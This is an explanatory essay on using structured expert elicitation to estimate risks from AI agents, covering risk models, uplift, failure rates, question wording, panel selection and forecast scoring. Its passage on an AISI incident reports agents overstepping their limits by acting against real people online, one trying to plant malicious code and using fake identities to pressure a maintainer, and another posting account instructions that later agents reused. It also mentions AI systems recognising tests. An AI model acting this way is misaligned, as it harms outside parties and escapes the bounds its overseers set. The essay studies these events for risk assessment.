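# Structured expert elicitation for estimating the risks of AI agents

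## What experts are asked to estimate, and why tests do not supply it

Structured expert elicitation is a family of methods for getting numerical estimates from experts when data are too scarce. An analyst puts the same carefully worded questions to several experts, collects their first answers separately, shows them how the others answered, and combines their final answers by a rule stated beforehand. Nuclear engineers have used such methods for decades to study accidents that have never happened. More recently, risk analysts have applied them to AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line, with little or no human direction along the way.

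An agent can cause harm because someone uses it to do so or because it goes wrong by itself. To estimate how likely either is, analysts need numbers for their risk models. These numbers are called risk parameters, and three kinds matter here.

A success probability is the chance that an actor or an agent completes a stated step under stated conditions. In a typical example from *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), Murray, Barrett and colleagues at SaferAI, a French non-profit, estimate a 50% chance that a ransomware gang without AI gets its code to run on the machines of a small or medium-sized company, with a plausible range from 20% to 90%.

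Uplift is the change in a risk parameter when an actor has access to a given AI system, compared with having none. If a gang has a 10% chance of writing a working piece of malware unaided and a 25% chance with an agent's help, the uplift is 15 percentage points, or a factor of 2.5. (Both ways of putting it are common, and they can give very different impressions of the same finding.)

A failure likelihood is the chance, per run or per period, that an agent does something harmful or outside its authorised task. If a company lets an agent tidy its cloud storage and the agent deletes the backups once in 20,000 runs, the failure likelihood is 0.005% per run. There is no obvious "without AI" figure to compare it with, and Murray and colleagues concede that their idea of a baseline applies differently to scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system.

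### A risk model in four factors

None of these numbers is much use alone. The model that Murray and colleagues use for deliberate misuse has four factors, and in its simplest form they multiply:

expected annual loss = actors × attempts per actor per year × probability of success × damage per success

The probability that an attack succeeds is itself a product, because an attack has several steps and all of them must work. The analyst multiplies the chance of the first step by the chance of the second given that the first has worked, and so on. Where an attacker has alternative routes to the same point, the analyst calculates the chance that at least one works by subtracting the chance that all of them fail from 1.

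Here is a small invented case, a type of ransomware attack with three steps.

| | Without AI | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 40 | 50 | 1.25 |
| Attempts per group per year | 25 | 30 | 1.2 |
| Step 1: getting into the network | 20% | 30% | 1.5 |
| Step 2: running code across it | 50% | 60% | 1.2 |
| Step 3: encrypting the data and getting paid | 40% | 40% | 1 |
| Success of the whole attack | 4% | 7.2% | 1.8 |
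| Damage per success | $500,000 | $600,000 | 1.2 |
| Expected annual loss | $20 million | $64.8 million | 3.24 |

The expected loss more than triples, even though no single input rises by more than half. This is the main argument for splitting the risk into parts. Someone who looked only at the hardest step would see a modest improvement and miss the extra groups and attempts.

Errors also multiply. Each column uses six estimates, and an expert who sets all six 20% too high gets almost three times the true loss. If the same expert makes the same error in both columns, it cancels out of the ratio but remains in the dollar figures. The ratio from such a model ("roughly threefold") is therefore probably safer to rely on than the dollar figure ("$65 million").

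Multiplying averages also assumes that the factors are independent, which they aren't. More groups will attempt an attack that has become easier, and Murray and colleagues say that they do not model this. Success rates at different steps are also related. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which grew out of a workshop with 22 experts, points out that an AI model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at evading detection. If two steps are each equally likely to have a success rate of 20% or 60%, the average chance of passing both is 16% when the rates are unrelated and 20% when they are always high together or low together. A risk model with ten parameters has 45 pairs that could be related in this way, and according to Jackson and colleagues most current models assume independence.

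Even the column without AI rests partly on judgement. Murray and colleagues start from historical frequencies and incident reports, but the note beside their 50% estimate reads "source material is weak". To check their review process, they gave a cybersecurity expert a scenario with twelve probabilities, three of which they had falsified along with the reasoning. They told him only that some values might be false, and he objected to all three. For the step of running code, the team had changed its 50% to 85%, and he suggested 60%. This is mildly reassuring about gross errors, but the check covered only three false values and one reviewer, who had been warned that some might be false.

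### Why benchmarks cannot fill the table

Developers already test their systems heavily, mostly on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a score. These scores cannot go straight into the right-hand column because they are in different units. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes capability scores as inputs to a risk model, and harm and likelihood as its output. For example, if a system solves 70% of a set of hacking puzzles, it does not follow that a criminal using it has a 70% chance of carrying out a successful attack.

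Benchmarks also become saturated, meaning that the best systems solve nearly every task and the scores no longer distinguish between them. Murray and colleagues therefore accept only benchmarks on which the leading models still fall well short of full marks, so any mapping from scores to risk is useful only for a limited time. Cybench, one of the benchmarks they rely on, consists of capture-the-flag exercises, in which hackers break into a prepared system to find a hidden string. Even if a system could solve all of them, how much it would help a real gang would still be a matter of opinion.

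Benchmark designers simplify and control test conditions so that others can reproduce and compare the results. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe also worried that AI systems may recognise when they are being tested, and that developers may game the scores or report them selectively.

Most cyber benchmarks lack an active defender, which is probably their most serious omission. Defenders of a real target patch systems, notice attacks and respond, and the two sides can keep reacting to each other for weeks. Jackson and colleagues welcome the more open-ended tests that some evaluators now run, such as the cyber ranges (simulated networks) of the UK's AI Security Institute, which come closer to real attacks.

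Some parameters have no benchmark. For example, no test of an AI system measures how many groups will decide to take up ransomware next year. For the steps of an attack, Murray and colleagues pick the benchmark with the most relevant tasks and acknowledge that the overlap is often imperfect. Analysts have more to work with in cybersecurity than in other fields because they can use MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, to divide an attack into steps. Jackson and colleagues know of no equivalent for biological or chemical weapons, manipulation or loss of control.

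Ruling out a low failure rate also takes a large number of test runs. If an agent completes 1,000 test runs without failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000, at the usual 95% confidence level. That rate would produce about 3,000 failures in a million real runs. The calculation also assumes that the test runs resemble the real ones.

Other kinds of evidence help somewhat. In an uplift study, researchers compare how people perform a task with and without an AI system, which is close to the input the risk model requires. But such studies are expensive, and each covers one AI model that a newer one soon replaces. Incident reports are scarce, and the common databases of software vulnerabilities typically do not record whether AI was involved. Jackson and colleagues add that as attackers use AI in everything they do, the figure for attacks without AI, which is the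 baseline for any estimate of uplift, will become increasingly hard to observe.

### The inference gap

The inference gap is the distance between what a test measures and what it implies about real-world risk. Jackson and colleagues call it an "operationalization gap". At present, bridging it falls mostly to experts. A typical question from Murray and colleagues asks roughly how likely a cybercrime group with full access to an AI model is to develop a specific type of malware, if a given benchmark task is the hardest the model can reliably solve. SaferAI asked questions of this kind in the Cybench pilot and the ransomware panel. The pilot was a March 2025 workshop about one step of an attack, and the panel was a December 2025 study in which nine experts considered a whole scenario.

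Jackson and colleagues are uneasy about how much now depends on such answers. They describe elicitation as, in part, "a compensatory mechanism for shortcomings in evaluation design", and warn that relying on it too heavily shifts the burden of uncertainty onto subjective judgement. This seems right. They also point out that experts with no data to calibrate on struggle to give informed answers, so experts are needed most where the tests are weakest, which is also where their answers deserve the least trust. Elicitation can make the inference from test to risk explicit, with a range and a reason that others can challenge, but it cannot add information that neither the tests nor the experts have.

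### A rate and its outcomes

Anyone who collects these estimates has to separate two kinds of uncertainty. Suppose an expert puts the success probability of the attack in the table at "4%, but it could be anything from 1% to 10%". This range reflects uncertainty about the rate, which better evidence would reduce. The second kind is chance variation, which no amount of study removes. Even someone who knew that the rate was exactly 4% could not say how many attacks will succeed next year. With 1,000 independent attempts a year, the average is 40 successes, and the count would lie between 28 and 52 in about 95 years out of 100.

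In this example, uncertainty about the rate matters far more than chance, since a rate of 1% would mean about 10 successes and a rate of 10% about 100. With rare events, chance often matters more. If an agent deletes the backups once in 20,000 runs on average, and a company runs it 1,000 times a year, about 95% of years will pass without an accident, so one year without an accident is very little evidence about the rate.

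Risk analysts distinguish epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge, from aleatory uncertainty, which comes from variation between cases. Murray and colleagues want experts to give only their epistemic uncertainty, so the range should cover the average success rate over all attempts, not the variation between attempts. An expert who widens the range because some companies have good defences and others have none has mistakenly included aleatory uncertainty.

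Murray and colleagues turn the experts' ranges into probability distributions and run a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly draws one value for each parameter and calculates the loss. All the spread in the output comes from uncertainty about the parameters, so it is a range for the *expected* annual loss, which is narrower than the range of losses that could occur in a particular year. Their abstract is less precise about this, giving an "X % probability of >$Y in annual cyber damages" as a sample result. They acknowledge that the method probably understates total risk where damages are fat-tailed, meaning that a few enormous losses make up much of the total.

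### What makes elicitation structured

Elicitation is structured when the analyst follows a fixed, recorded procedure in which experts first answer separately, then receive feedback, and a stated rule is used to combine their answers. One specialist's opinion, a number produced in a meeting, and a staff poll are all informal judgement. They may be good, but an outsider cannot tell whether the most senior person spoke first or how dissenting views were handled.

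Structured elicitation has three main protocols. In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously over several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers and reasons before they revise their own. Under the IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate), each expert makes an estimate alone, discusses it with the others and then makes a second one. The analyst combines the second estimates without asking for consensus. Roger Cooke's classical model gives more weight to experts who score better on seed questions, to which the analyst knows or will soon know the answers.

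The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed Delphi early in the Cold War, but the use of expert judgement in models like the one above came from nuclear safety. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study. Jackson and colleagues describe it as the first large-scale attempt to break a catastrophic failure into smaller events, give each a probability, and combine these into a figure for the whole. The Commission's later study of severe accidents at five American plants, NUREG-1150, published in final form in 1990, added formal panels of experts. When neither experiments nor computer codes could settle a quantity, such as the pressure at which a containment building would fail, specialists were trained in probability and then gave their own distributions with written reasons. Analysts averaged the distributions. Those panels could reason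 from physics and list the parts of the machine they were assessing. Jackson and colleagues doubt that such a list is possible for AI systems, which operate in open-ended settings and can fail in ways that nobody specified in advance.

### What the EU Code of Practice asks for

European regulation has given the subject some urgency. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to meet their obligations under the AI Act. Its *Safety & Security Chapter* covers only the providers of the most advanced models. Under Measure 3.3, signatories model each systemic risk with "at least state-of-the-art" methods, building on scenarios they have already written. Under Measure 3.4, they use state-of-the-art methods to estimate the probability and severity of the harm.

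That is less demanding than it sounds. An estimate under Measure 3.4 may be a probability distribution, but it may also be a single word such as "moderate". Expert interviews and panels do appear in the chapter, in Measure 3.1, as one of eight examples of how a developer might gather background information. Measure 1.1 also lets developers draw on aggregate forecasts and surveys when they estimate how soon a model will reach the next tier of risk. Neither passage makes elicitation a required step in estimating a risk. (The chapter does require "model elicitation", which is something else: getting an AI model to show its full abilities in a test.)

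It is unclear how far the words "state of the art" push developers towards numbers. Measure 3.3 names no method, and Jackson and colleagues find no consensus on which methods would qualify. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes the same lack of settled science across the field and attributes it to the speed of technical change. A clause in Measure 4.1 may matter more. The measure has signatories add a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable, and that margin must allow for, among other things, the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". A developer whose assessment rests on a panel of experts would then need to know how often such panels have been right.

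## Writing questions that experts can answer

Nobody can check a panel's record unless its questions had definite answers. The question "How likely is it that AI agents will help criminals break into companies?" has no definite answer, because one expert may picture a teenager with a chatbot and another a professional gang running hundreds of agents. Their estimates could differ a hundredfold even if they agreed about AI. Careful studies have this problem too. Experts misread some questions in the Cybench pilot, and an ambiguous question about ransoms caused similar trouble for SaferAI.

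### From a worry to a question

The analyst should specify every detail that would change the answer and that the experts should not have to guess. In the invented example below, the description of the attackers follows a RAND scale that grades hacking operations by people, time and money.

| What to fix | Example |
|---|---|
| The agent's capability | Solves a named hacking task more than nine times out of ten, and usually fails at harder ones |
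| Its tools and access | A command line and the open internet, with no refusals |
| The attackers | Ten experienced professionals with $1 million and their own attack infrastructure |
| The target's defences | A company of 200 people that installs security updates within 30 days and has nobody on watch at night |
| Time allowed | Three months |
| Attempts | One company per group, with as many tries as the group likes |
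| The event that counts | The group runs its own code on at least one of the company's servers |

The question then becomes, "If 100 such groups each attack one such company, how many will run their own code on one of its servers within three months?" Asking about 100 cases makes clear that experts should average over the differences between companies rather than include them in their range.

Decision analysts check a draft question with the clairvoyant test. They imagine someone who knows every fact about the future but cannot read the analyst's mind, and ask whether that person could answer the question without asking what any of its words mean. "Gains access to the company" fails the test because a stolen password that works once might or might not count. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) avoids the same ambiguity by setting four conditions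 for "elite exploits", its term for the attack code behind the most destructive worms (programs that spread by themselves from one computer to the next). The code must work without any action by the victim, let the attacker run programs remotely, give at least an administrator's privileges, and be effective against more than 10 million systems.

The agent's capability is usually the hardest part of a question to specify. Murray and colleagues describe it by the hardest benchmark task the agent can reliably solve, and ask experts to infer what else it could do. They repeat each question for about five tasks of increasing difficulty and interpolate between the answers, so the results can be reused when a new model is released. The drawback is that this leaves most of the inference to the experts, and some have told SaferAI that the benchmark task had little to do with the step they were estimating.

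Halstead and Righetti, of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), instead asked experts to suppose a study had found that, with access to the best AI models, 25% of moderately skilled lone hackers could develop an elite exploit in three months of full-time work. This finding is much closer to the risk, so experts have less to infer. But a developer would need to run an expensive study to find out whether its model meets the condition. If the decision concerns one existing system, it is probably best to describe that system as fully as possible, though this means starting again for the next one.

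To estimate uplift, the analyst has to ask two questions that are identical except for the AI. The analyst also has to state what the attackers use in the comparison case, and published studies differ on this. Murray and colleagues compare with attackers who make little or no use of AI, whereas Halstead and Righetti compare with a world in which AI stops improving. A threefold increase would therefore mean something different in each study. Experts also need to know whether the defenders have the same AI system, which can easily matter as much as whether the attackers do.

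### Per run or per year

Suppose the agent that tidies cloud storage has a 0.1% chance of deleting the backups in any one run. Over *n* independent runs, the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − 0.001)ⁿ

which is about 10% for 100 runs, 63% for 1,000 and almost 100% for 10,000. (It is 63% for 1,000 runs rather than 100% because, although the average is one failure, some batches of 1,000 have several and 37% have none.)

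Confusing per-run and per-year probabilities can distort an estimate more than disagreement between experts does. For example, an expert might believe that an agent has a 10% chance of deleting the backups at some point in a year of 1,000 runs, which is about 0.01% per run. If the form asks for a per-run figure and the expert writes 10%, the estimate is almost a thousand times too high. It is safer to let experts answer in the unit they think in, state the number of runs, and leave the conversion to the analyst.

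The same formula applies to years. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, experts and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts) thought a major AI-driven harm event more likely than not by 2050. If the chance were the same every year, it would be more than about 2.8% a year. I suspect few people who readily give one of these equivalent figures would give the other.

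If an AI agent has a 0.1% chance of deleting the backups in each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one deletion in 1,000 runs is about 63%. But the runs often aren't independent, because every copy of an agent shares the same flaws. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the current version has a flaw that makes it delete the backups in 1% of runs, and that without the flaw it never does so. The average is still 0.1% per run, but the chance of at least one deletion in 1,000 runs is now about 10%, and if any occur there will probably be about ten. An analyst who suspects a shared flaw should ask experts separately how likely the flaw is and how often it would cause a failure.

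### Starting from test data

To estimate how likely a failure is, the analyst should start with any existing test runs and ask experts only how far the results apply elsewhere. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) obtained an unusually relevant set of runs by accident. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its security team noticed data leaving a test system on 28 July 2026, during an exercise in which agents tried to solve a hacking challenge on a simulated network. AISI had run the exercise 122 times with seven AI models. In ten of the runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and created fake identities to press the maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused.

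Ten out of 122 is about 8% (95% interval roughly 4.5% to 14%), but this average describes none of the seven models well.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 21% | 11–35% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.5–15% |
| Five others | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0–8% |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8% | 4.5–14% |

The rate also depends on which events are counted. AISI catalogued 19 separate actions in those ten runs, most of them part of one sustained effort by a single agent, and has found no resulting real-world harm. The rate from the same test is 8% for unsanctioned action and zero for actual harm. A question about "incidents" would leave each expert to decide which of the two to count.

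The intervals are probably also too narrow, because the runs were not independent. One agent publicly posted offers to collaborate with others on the same challenge and instructions for reusing its accounts, which later agents found and used.

AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In a number of runs, a misconfigured prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the task without going beyond its scope, though some agents misbehaved even with the right instructions. Nobody had told the agents to stay off the live internet or to leave real people alone. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is in other contexts. *AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) finds that even for a smaller change, such as a stricter safety check on an agent already in use, logged rates carry over only if nothing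 else changes and the agent does not anticipate the change.

Experts who are asked "How often will agents do this in deployment?" have to allow for every difference between the test and deployment at once. I think it is better to change one condition at a time. The analyst could start from the nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs that went wrong and ask how many runs in 1,000 would go wrong if the prompts were correct. The next questions would add the developer's filters, then an explicit instruction to stay within the simulated network, and finally replace the hacking challenge with ordinary programming work. Evaluators could check the first few answers by repeating the test with those changes. Experts will tend to keep their estimates too close to the starting figure, but they will all have started from the same one.

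Errors in a chain like this can multiply. If experts think that each of the four changes makes the behaviour five times rarer, the estimated rate falls from 21% to about 0.03%. If the true factor is three each time, the rate is about 0.3%, nearly eight times the estimate. Some differences, such as longer tasks or less monitoring, could also push the rate up, and an analyst who lists only the reassuring ones biases the result before the experts answer any questions.

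### When nothing has gone wrong

Most tests of a commercial agent will produce no serious failures. When a test produces none, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3 divided by the number of runs, which is 1% after 300 runs (0.99³⁰⁰ is about 5%). By the same rule, the lack of known harm in AISI's 122 runs is compatible with a harm rate of up to about 2.5% under those conditions.

Three hundred runs without a failure put an upper bound on an agent's failure rate but don't show how far below that bound the rate is. They are compatible with a rate of 1%, which at 1,000 runs a year means ten failures a year, and with a rate of one in a million, which means one failure in a thousand years. Laplace's rule of succession gives an estimate between the two by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the data. The result is 1 in 302, or about 0.3%. But the rule assumes that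 every rate from 0% to 100% was equally likely before the test, which hardly anyone believes of an agent that a company is about to release.

The analyst shows experts the upper bound on the agent's rate of misbehavior and asks where below it the rate lies and why. Useful reasons include near misses in the transcripts, how hard testers had to push before the agent misbehaved, and the record of earlier versions. An expert who has none of these should give a range that covers several powers of ten, and the analyst shouldn't press them to narrow it.

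### Splitting a scenario into steps

For a misuse scenario, analysts usually ask about each step of the attack, and every question after the first has to be conditional: "Given that the group is already inside the network, how often does it manage to run its code on a server?"

Five steps at 50% each give a 3% chance of overall success, and five steps at 60% give 8%. These results differ by a factor of 2.5, though few experts could justify choosing 50% over 60% for a step. If the expert's errors at the five steps were unrelated, they would partly cancel, and the typical error in the product would be closer to a factor of 1.5. This cancellation is an advantage of splitting a question into steps, but it disappears if the expert is too optimistic about AI at every step.

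The analyst also has to decide how alternative routes combine. Suppose an attacker can get data out of a company through a covert network channel, which works 30% of the time, or through an insider with a USB stick, which works 50% of the time. If the attacker can try both and the attempts are independent, the chance of success is 65%. Murray and colleagues also allow for cases in which taking one route rules out the other, for instance because it risks exposure. An attacker who picks at random then has a 40% chance of success, and one who always picks the better route has a 50% chance. Experts who are not told which case applies will give figures that the analyst cannot combine correctly.

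Murray and colleagues keep splitting an attack into smaller steps until an expert could estimate each one. They leave out steps that the attack doesn't need and steps whose failure modes they have already counted. They also stop splitting a step when they have data on how often it succeeds but not on how attackers achieve it, because listing the mechanisms would add more error than it removed.

Any list of routes to success will miss some. Engineers normally include a "leak" term for causes missing from the model, but Murray and colleagues set it to zero for simplicity. Any route they did not think of therefore lowers their estimate of the risk.

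### Steps that rise and fall together

Conditional wording matters most when a factor the questions do not mention affects several steps at once. Suppose half of all companies have weak defences, so that each of five steps succeeds 60% of the time, and half have strong defences, so that each succeeds 20% of the time. Multiplying the average of 40% by itself five times gives an overall success rate of 1%, but the true rate is 3.9%, because nearly all the successful attacks are on companies with weak defences.

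An expert who answers the conditional questions perfectly will get this right. Most attacks that pass the first step are on weak companies, so the correct answer for the second step is 50%, and the next three are about 56%, 59% and 60%. The correct answers rise even though the steps are equally hard. I doubt many experts make this adjustment unprompted, so the question should include a reminder, such as "You are now considering only the companies where the first two steps worked. How do they differ from the rest?" The analyst can also ask about weak and strong companies separately and combine the results.

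An analyst can also handle the dependence formally by adding the shared cause, such as the attacker's skill, to the model and letting it influence several steps. If nobody can name the cause, the analyst can instead use a copula, a function that specifies how closely several uncertain quantities move together. Murray and colleagues describe both methods but used neither in their cyber models. SaferAI avoided copulas because experts would have to estimate the copulas' parameters as well, and poor estimates might do more harm than assuming independence. That is a fair point, but independence is also an estimate, and probably a bad one for steps that depend on the same AI system.

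The burden on experts is already heavy. With 20 parameters and five levels of AI capability, each expert gives 100 answers per round. Murray and colleagues ask for four numbers per answer (a lowest and a highest plausible value, a best guess, and the expert's confidence in the range), so each expert gives 800 numbers over two rounds for one risk model. They report that one model can take up to a month of part-time work from people with a rare combination of skills. To save effort, they do not ask about uplift for steps that succeed more than 85% of the time without AI.

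### Asking for the total instead

The alternative is to ask experts about the outcome itself, which takes each person much less time and lets many more take part. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), for example, surveyed 272 experts, who estimated how severe the harm from each type of risk would be over five years under two scenarios. Such estimates can help rank risks, but a developer can't use them to decide which step of an attack to block.

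Whole-scenario questions can be precise, though. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts and 22 generalist forecasters estimated the risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and how particular AI capabilities would change it. The question fixes the event, the threshold and the year, and leaves open only how the epidemic would come about.

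Fabien Roger, an AI safety researcher, thinks that questions of this kind are probably better. If cybersecurity experts see an AI system and everything known about what it can do, he thinks their direct estimate of the annual damage should be more accurate than a figure that analysts build up from attackers, techniques and targets. His main argument is that such calculations leave out responses that could change the total enormously. The number of attacks could rise sharply if they become very profitable. If losses mount, companies will spend more on defence and governments may intervene. Defenders can also use AI to find the holes in their own software. An expert asked only to estimate one step of an attack cannot account for these effects.

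SaferAI has replied that when experts give very different estimates of the total risk, nobody can tell whether they disagree about the risk or have imagined different scenarios. Narrow questions make it easier to get everyone to picture the same thing, so any remaining disagreement is about the risk. Splitting a question also shows where the risk comes from, which defenders want to know. Experts at SaferAI's workshops said that narrower questions were easier to reason about, and some studies from the 1980s and 1990s found that splitting improved judgements. SaferAI concedes that these studies may not apply to its models, and that any improvement may be lost when the answers are combined.

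I think the argument about different readings is weaker than it looks. Murray and colleagues warn that experts answering a narrow question may each imagine a different mechanism, so that their combined estimates describe no coherent scenario. They add that a question about the overall outcome avoids this problem, because the outcome is the same whichever path an expert imagines. Roger points out that if experts agree on every step but not on the total, they must disagree with the analyst's model, and an analyst who asks only about the steps will miss that disagreement.

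Roger's proposal also has a weakness, because it works only if experts who give a total consider profits, defences and governments. They may forget all three, and nobody could tell from the number. Roger does want experts to explain their reasoning, with explicit models if needed. That would help, but the experts would then be doing some of the work of splitting the question into parts.

There is a little evidence from studies that used both methods. Halstead and Righetti built a simple model of the risk from worms and also asked experts and superforecasters about the total. In the model, the AI capability described earlier raised the expected damage from the first major worm by roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year. In the direct answers, it about tripled the median chance of at least one worm causing $10 billion or more in damage in 2026, and raised median total damage two- to fivefold.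 The two methods gave broadly similar estimates of the size of the risk. Respondents disagreed much more about specific parameters, such as how willing states are to release worms. SaferAI reports the opposite from its workshops, and Roger worries about a different pattern.

This agreement is limited evidence that the estimates are accurate. Each wave of the survey had only 17 to 21 respondents, and all of them had received an earlier version of the report, which may be why their totals were similar. Two methods can also agree and both be wrong. The same caution applies to GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, in which a simple model put the annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist at 0.1%, rising to 0.6% with a specified AI capability. Experts and forecasters gave similar median ranges, but they were reviewing the report at the time.

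Until someone scores the two methods against real outcomes, it seems best to ask experts for both the probability of each step and a direct estimate of the total. SaferAI would like to do this but cites the time and cost of cybersecurity experts as an obstacle. That seems a poor reason to leave out the direct question entirely, since asking it once at each of five capability levels would add five answers to a hundred. If an expert's steps multiply to 3% but their direct estimate is 15%, the analyst can ask why. The expert may have thought of a route that the model lacks, set the steps too low, or given the total too little thought, and their answer would show the analyst what to correct.

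## Choosing the experts, and how accurate experts have been about AI

An analyst who wants to estimate how much an AI agent would help a ransomware gang can ask three kinds of people. A security specialist who investigates break-ins knows how gangs work and where their attacks usually fail. An AI researcher knows what agents can do and how quickly that is changing. A trained forecaster may know little about either subject, but has practised turning scattered evidence into probabilities and has later found out how accurate those probabilities were.

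Few people know both AI and the domain being studied. For the biosecurity study *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025), the Forecasting Research Institute found 46 experts in places including leading molecular biology laboratories, biosecurity think tanks, and workshops on AI and biosecurity. Even so, only 59% of them reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and that figure does not account for knowledge of AI.

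The usual remedy is a mixed panel whose members can question each other. The analyst can also divide the work, with AI researchers estimating what the agent will be able to do and security specialists estimating what an attacker could do with such an agent. Either way, the specialists should watch the agent attempt some relevant tasks before they answer, because people who have never used the system learn little from a benchmark score.

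### Reputation and accuracy

An analyst who is new to a field will usually ask its members whom to invite. Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011), in *Expert Status and Performance*, tested whether people with a high reputation give better answers. They ran six workshops in Australia and New Zealand with 123 people from fields such as medicine, epidemiology and ecology. After brief introductions, the participants privately rated themselves and each other from 0 to 10 on how well they would answer the questions. Each then answered five to ten factual questions whose answers the organisers knew, saw the other participants' answers, usually discussed them, and answered again.

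The participants agreed about who the experts were. The correlation between people's ratings of themselves and their colleagues' ratings of them ranged from 0.68 to 0.94 across the workshops, even where most of them had only just met. But the ratings were a poor guide to accuracy. Their correlation with the accuracy of the final answers ranged from −0.12, where highly rated participants were slightly less accurate, to 0.47, where they were more accurate, and it was not statistically significant in any workshop.

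These results do not rule out a link between reputation and accuracy, because in groups this small a correlation had to reach about 0.4 to 0.55 to be significant. The average correlation over the six workshops, weighted by size, is about 0.18 in favour of highly regarded experts, which would explain about 3% of the variance in accuracy. This is only a weak reason to prefer them, but it does not justify leaving them out. In the workshop on frogs, several of the most experienced people improved a lot after the group clarified the questions, so bad wording may have hidden some of their knowledge.

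Burgman and colleagues also compared the most highly regarded person in each workshop with the group's average. The average was about as good or better in five workshops and slightly worse in the sixth. The comparison favours the group somewhat, because it uses the group's answers from after the discussion but the individual's answers from before it.

None of this concerned AI, and the questions had known answers, unlike questions about risk parameters. Still, building a panel by asking well-known people to recommend others is probably a mistake. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* warns that choosing people by experience, self-rating or recommendation also tends to produce panels of similar age, gender and credentials. Analysts can find out which members are accurate by testing them with seed questions, as in Cooke's classical model.

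### Conflicts of interest and shared views

The people who know most about an unreleased agent work for the company that built it, and many of them own shares in it. Outsiders have financial interests too, since security firms sell protection against attacks and a safety researcher's next grant may depend on the danger seeming real. If the analyst excluded everyone with a stake, few knowledgeable people would remain. It seems better to ask the developer's staff for facts about the system and ask other experts for the estimates. Where that isn't possible, the analyst can publish each expert's employer and funding and show how the result changes without the experts who have a direct interest.

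Colleagues may also share a view for reasons other than money. METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, surveyed people about how much AI tools had changed the value of their work. Its own staff reported the smallest change of any subgroup. METR thinks they may have remembered its earlier finding that people overestimate how much AI speeds them up.

A survey by AI Digest, a website about AI, attracted an even more distinctive group. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, 421 people made forecasts for the end of 2025, and most of them had heard of the survey through AI Digest's newsletter and posts on X. Three-quarters of the forecasters thought there was more than a 10% chance that AI able to do every job better than humans would lead to extremely bad outcomes, such as extinction. But those who expected such AI by 2030 forecast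 the year's events about as accurately as those who expected it later, so strong views about the long run apparently did little to reduce the accuracy of forecasts one year ahead.

### How many experts

Burgman and colleagues worked with groups of 13 to 25. *Evaluation of a Performance-Based Expert Elicitation* (Aspinall, Cooke and colleagues, 2016) describes a World Health Organization study of foodborne disease that had 134 panels, with an average of 13 experts each. The study had 72 participants, so each must have sat on about 24 panels on average. SaferAI's ransomware panel had nine members.

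Averaging experts' estimates reduces only the errors they do not share. Suppose that any two experts' errors have a correlation of 0.3. The typical error of an average of five experts is then about 34% smaller than one expert's error. The reduction is 39% with ten experts and 42% with twenty, and it cannot exceed 45% however many are added. If the correlation is 0.6, the limit is 23%. A panel of ten experts who are likely to make different errors is therefore more useful than a panel of twenty from the same research community.

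Comparing groups within a panel requires many more people. Inviting a few extra experts is also wise, since some drop out between rounds. When the Forecasting Research Institute went back to 77 forecasters after three months, 12 did not answer.

### Scoring a forecast

For yes-or-no questions, the usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score. It is the average squared difference between the probability *p* that the forecaster gave and the outcome *o*, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

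Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who is always certain and always wrong scores 1. Anyone can score 0.25 by answering 50% every time. (Some authors add the squared errors for both possible outcomes, which doubles these figures.)

The AI Digest survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its official risk level for its models in several areas during 2025. Three of these questions had a clear outcome.

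| Area | Median forecast | Raised? | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 60% | Yes | 0.16 |
| Model autonomy | 65% | Yes | 0.12 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | 30% | Yes | 0.49 |
| Average | | | 0.26 |

The median forecasts did marginally worse than 50% every time would have done, although three questions are far too few to judge anyone's skill.

The Brier score rewards forecasters for being calibrated, meaning that events they call 20% likely happen about 20% of the time, and for giving higher probabilities to the events that happen than to those that don't. Suppose two of ten possible events occur. A forecaster who gave each event a 20% chance is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.16 (lower is better). One who gave 60% to the two that occurred and 10% to the others scores 0.04.

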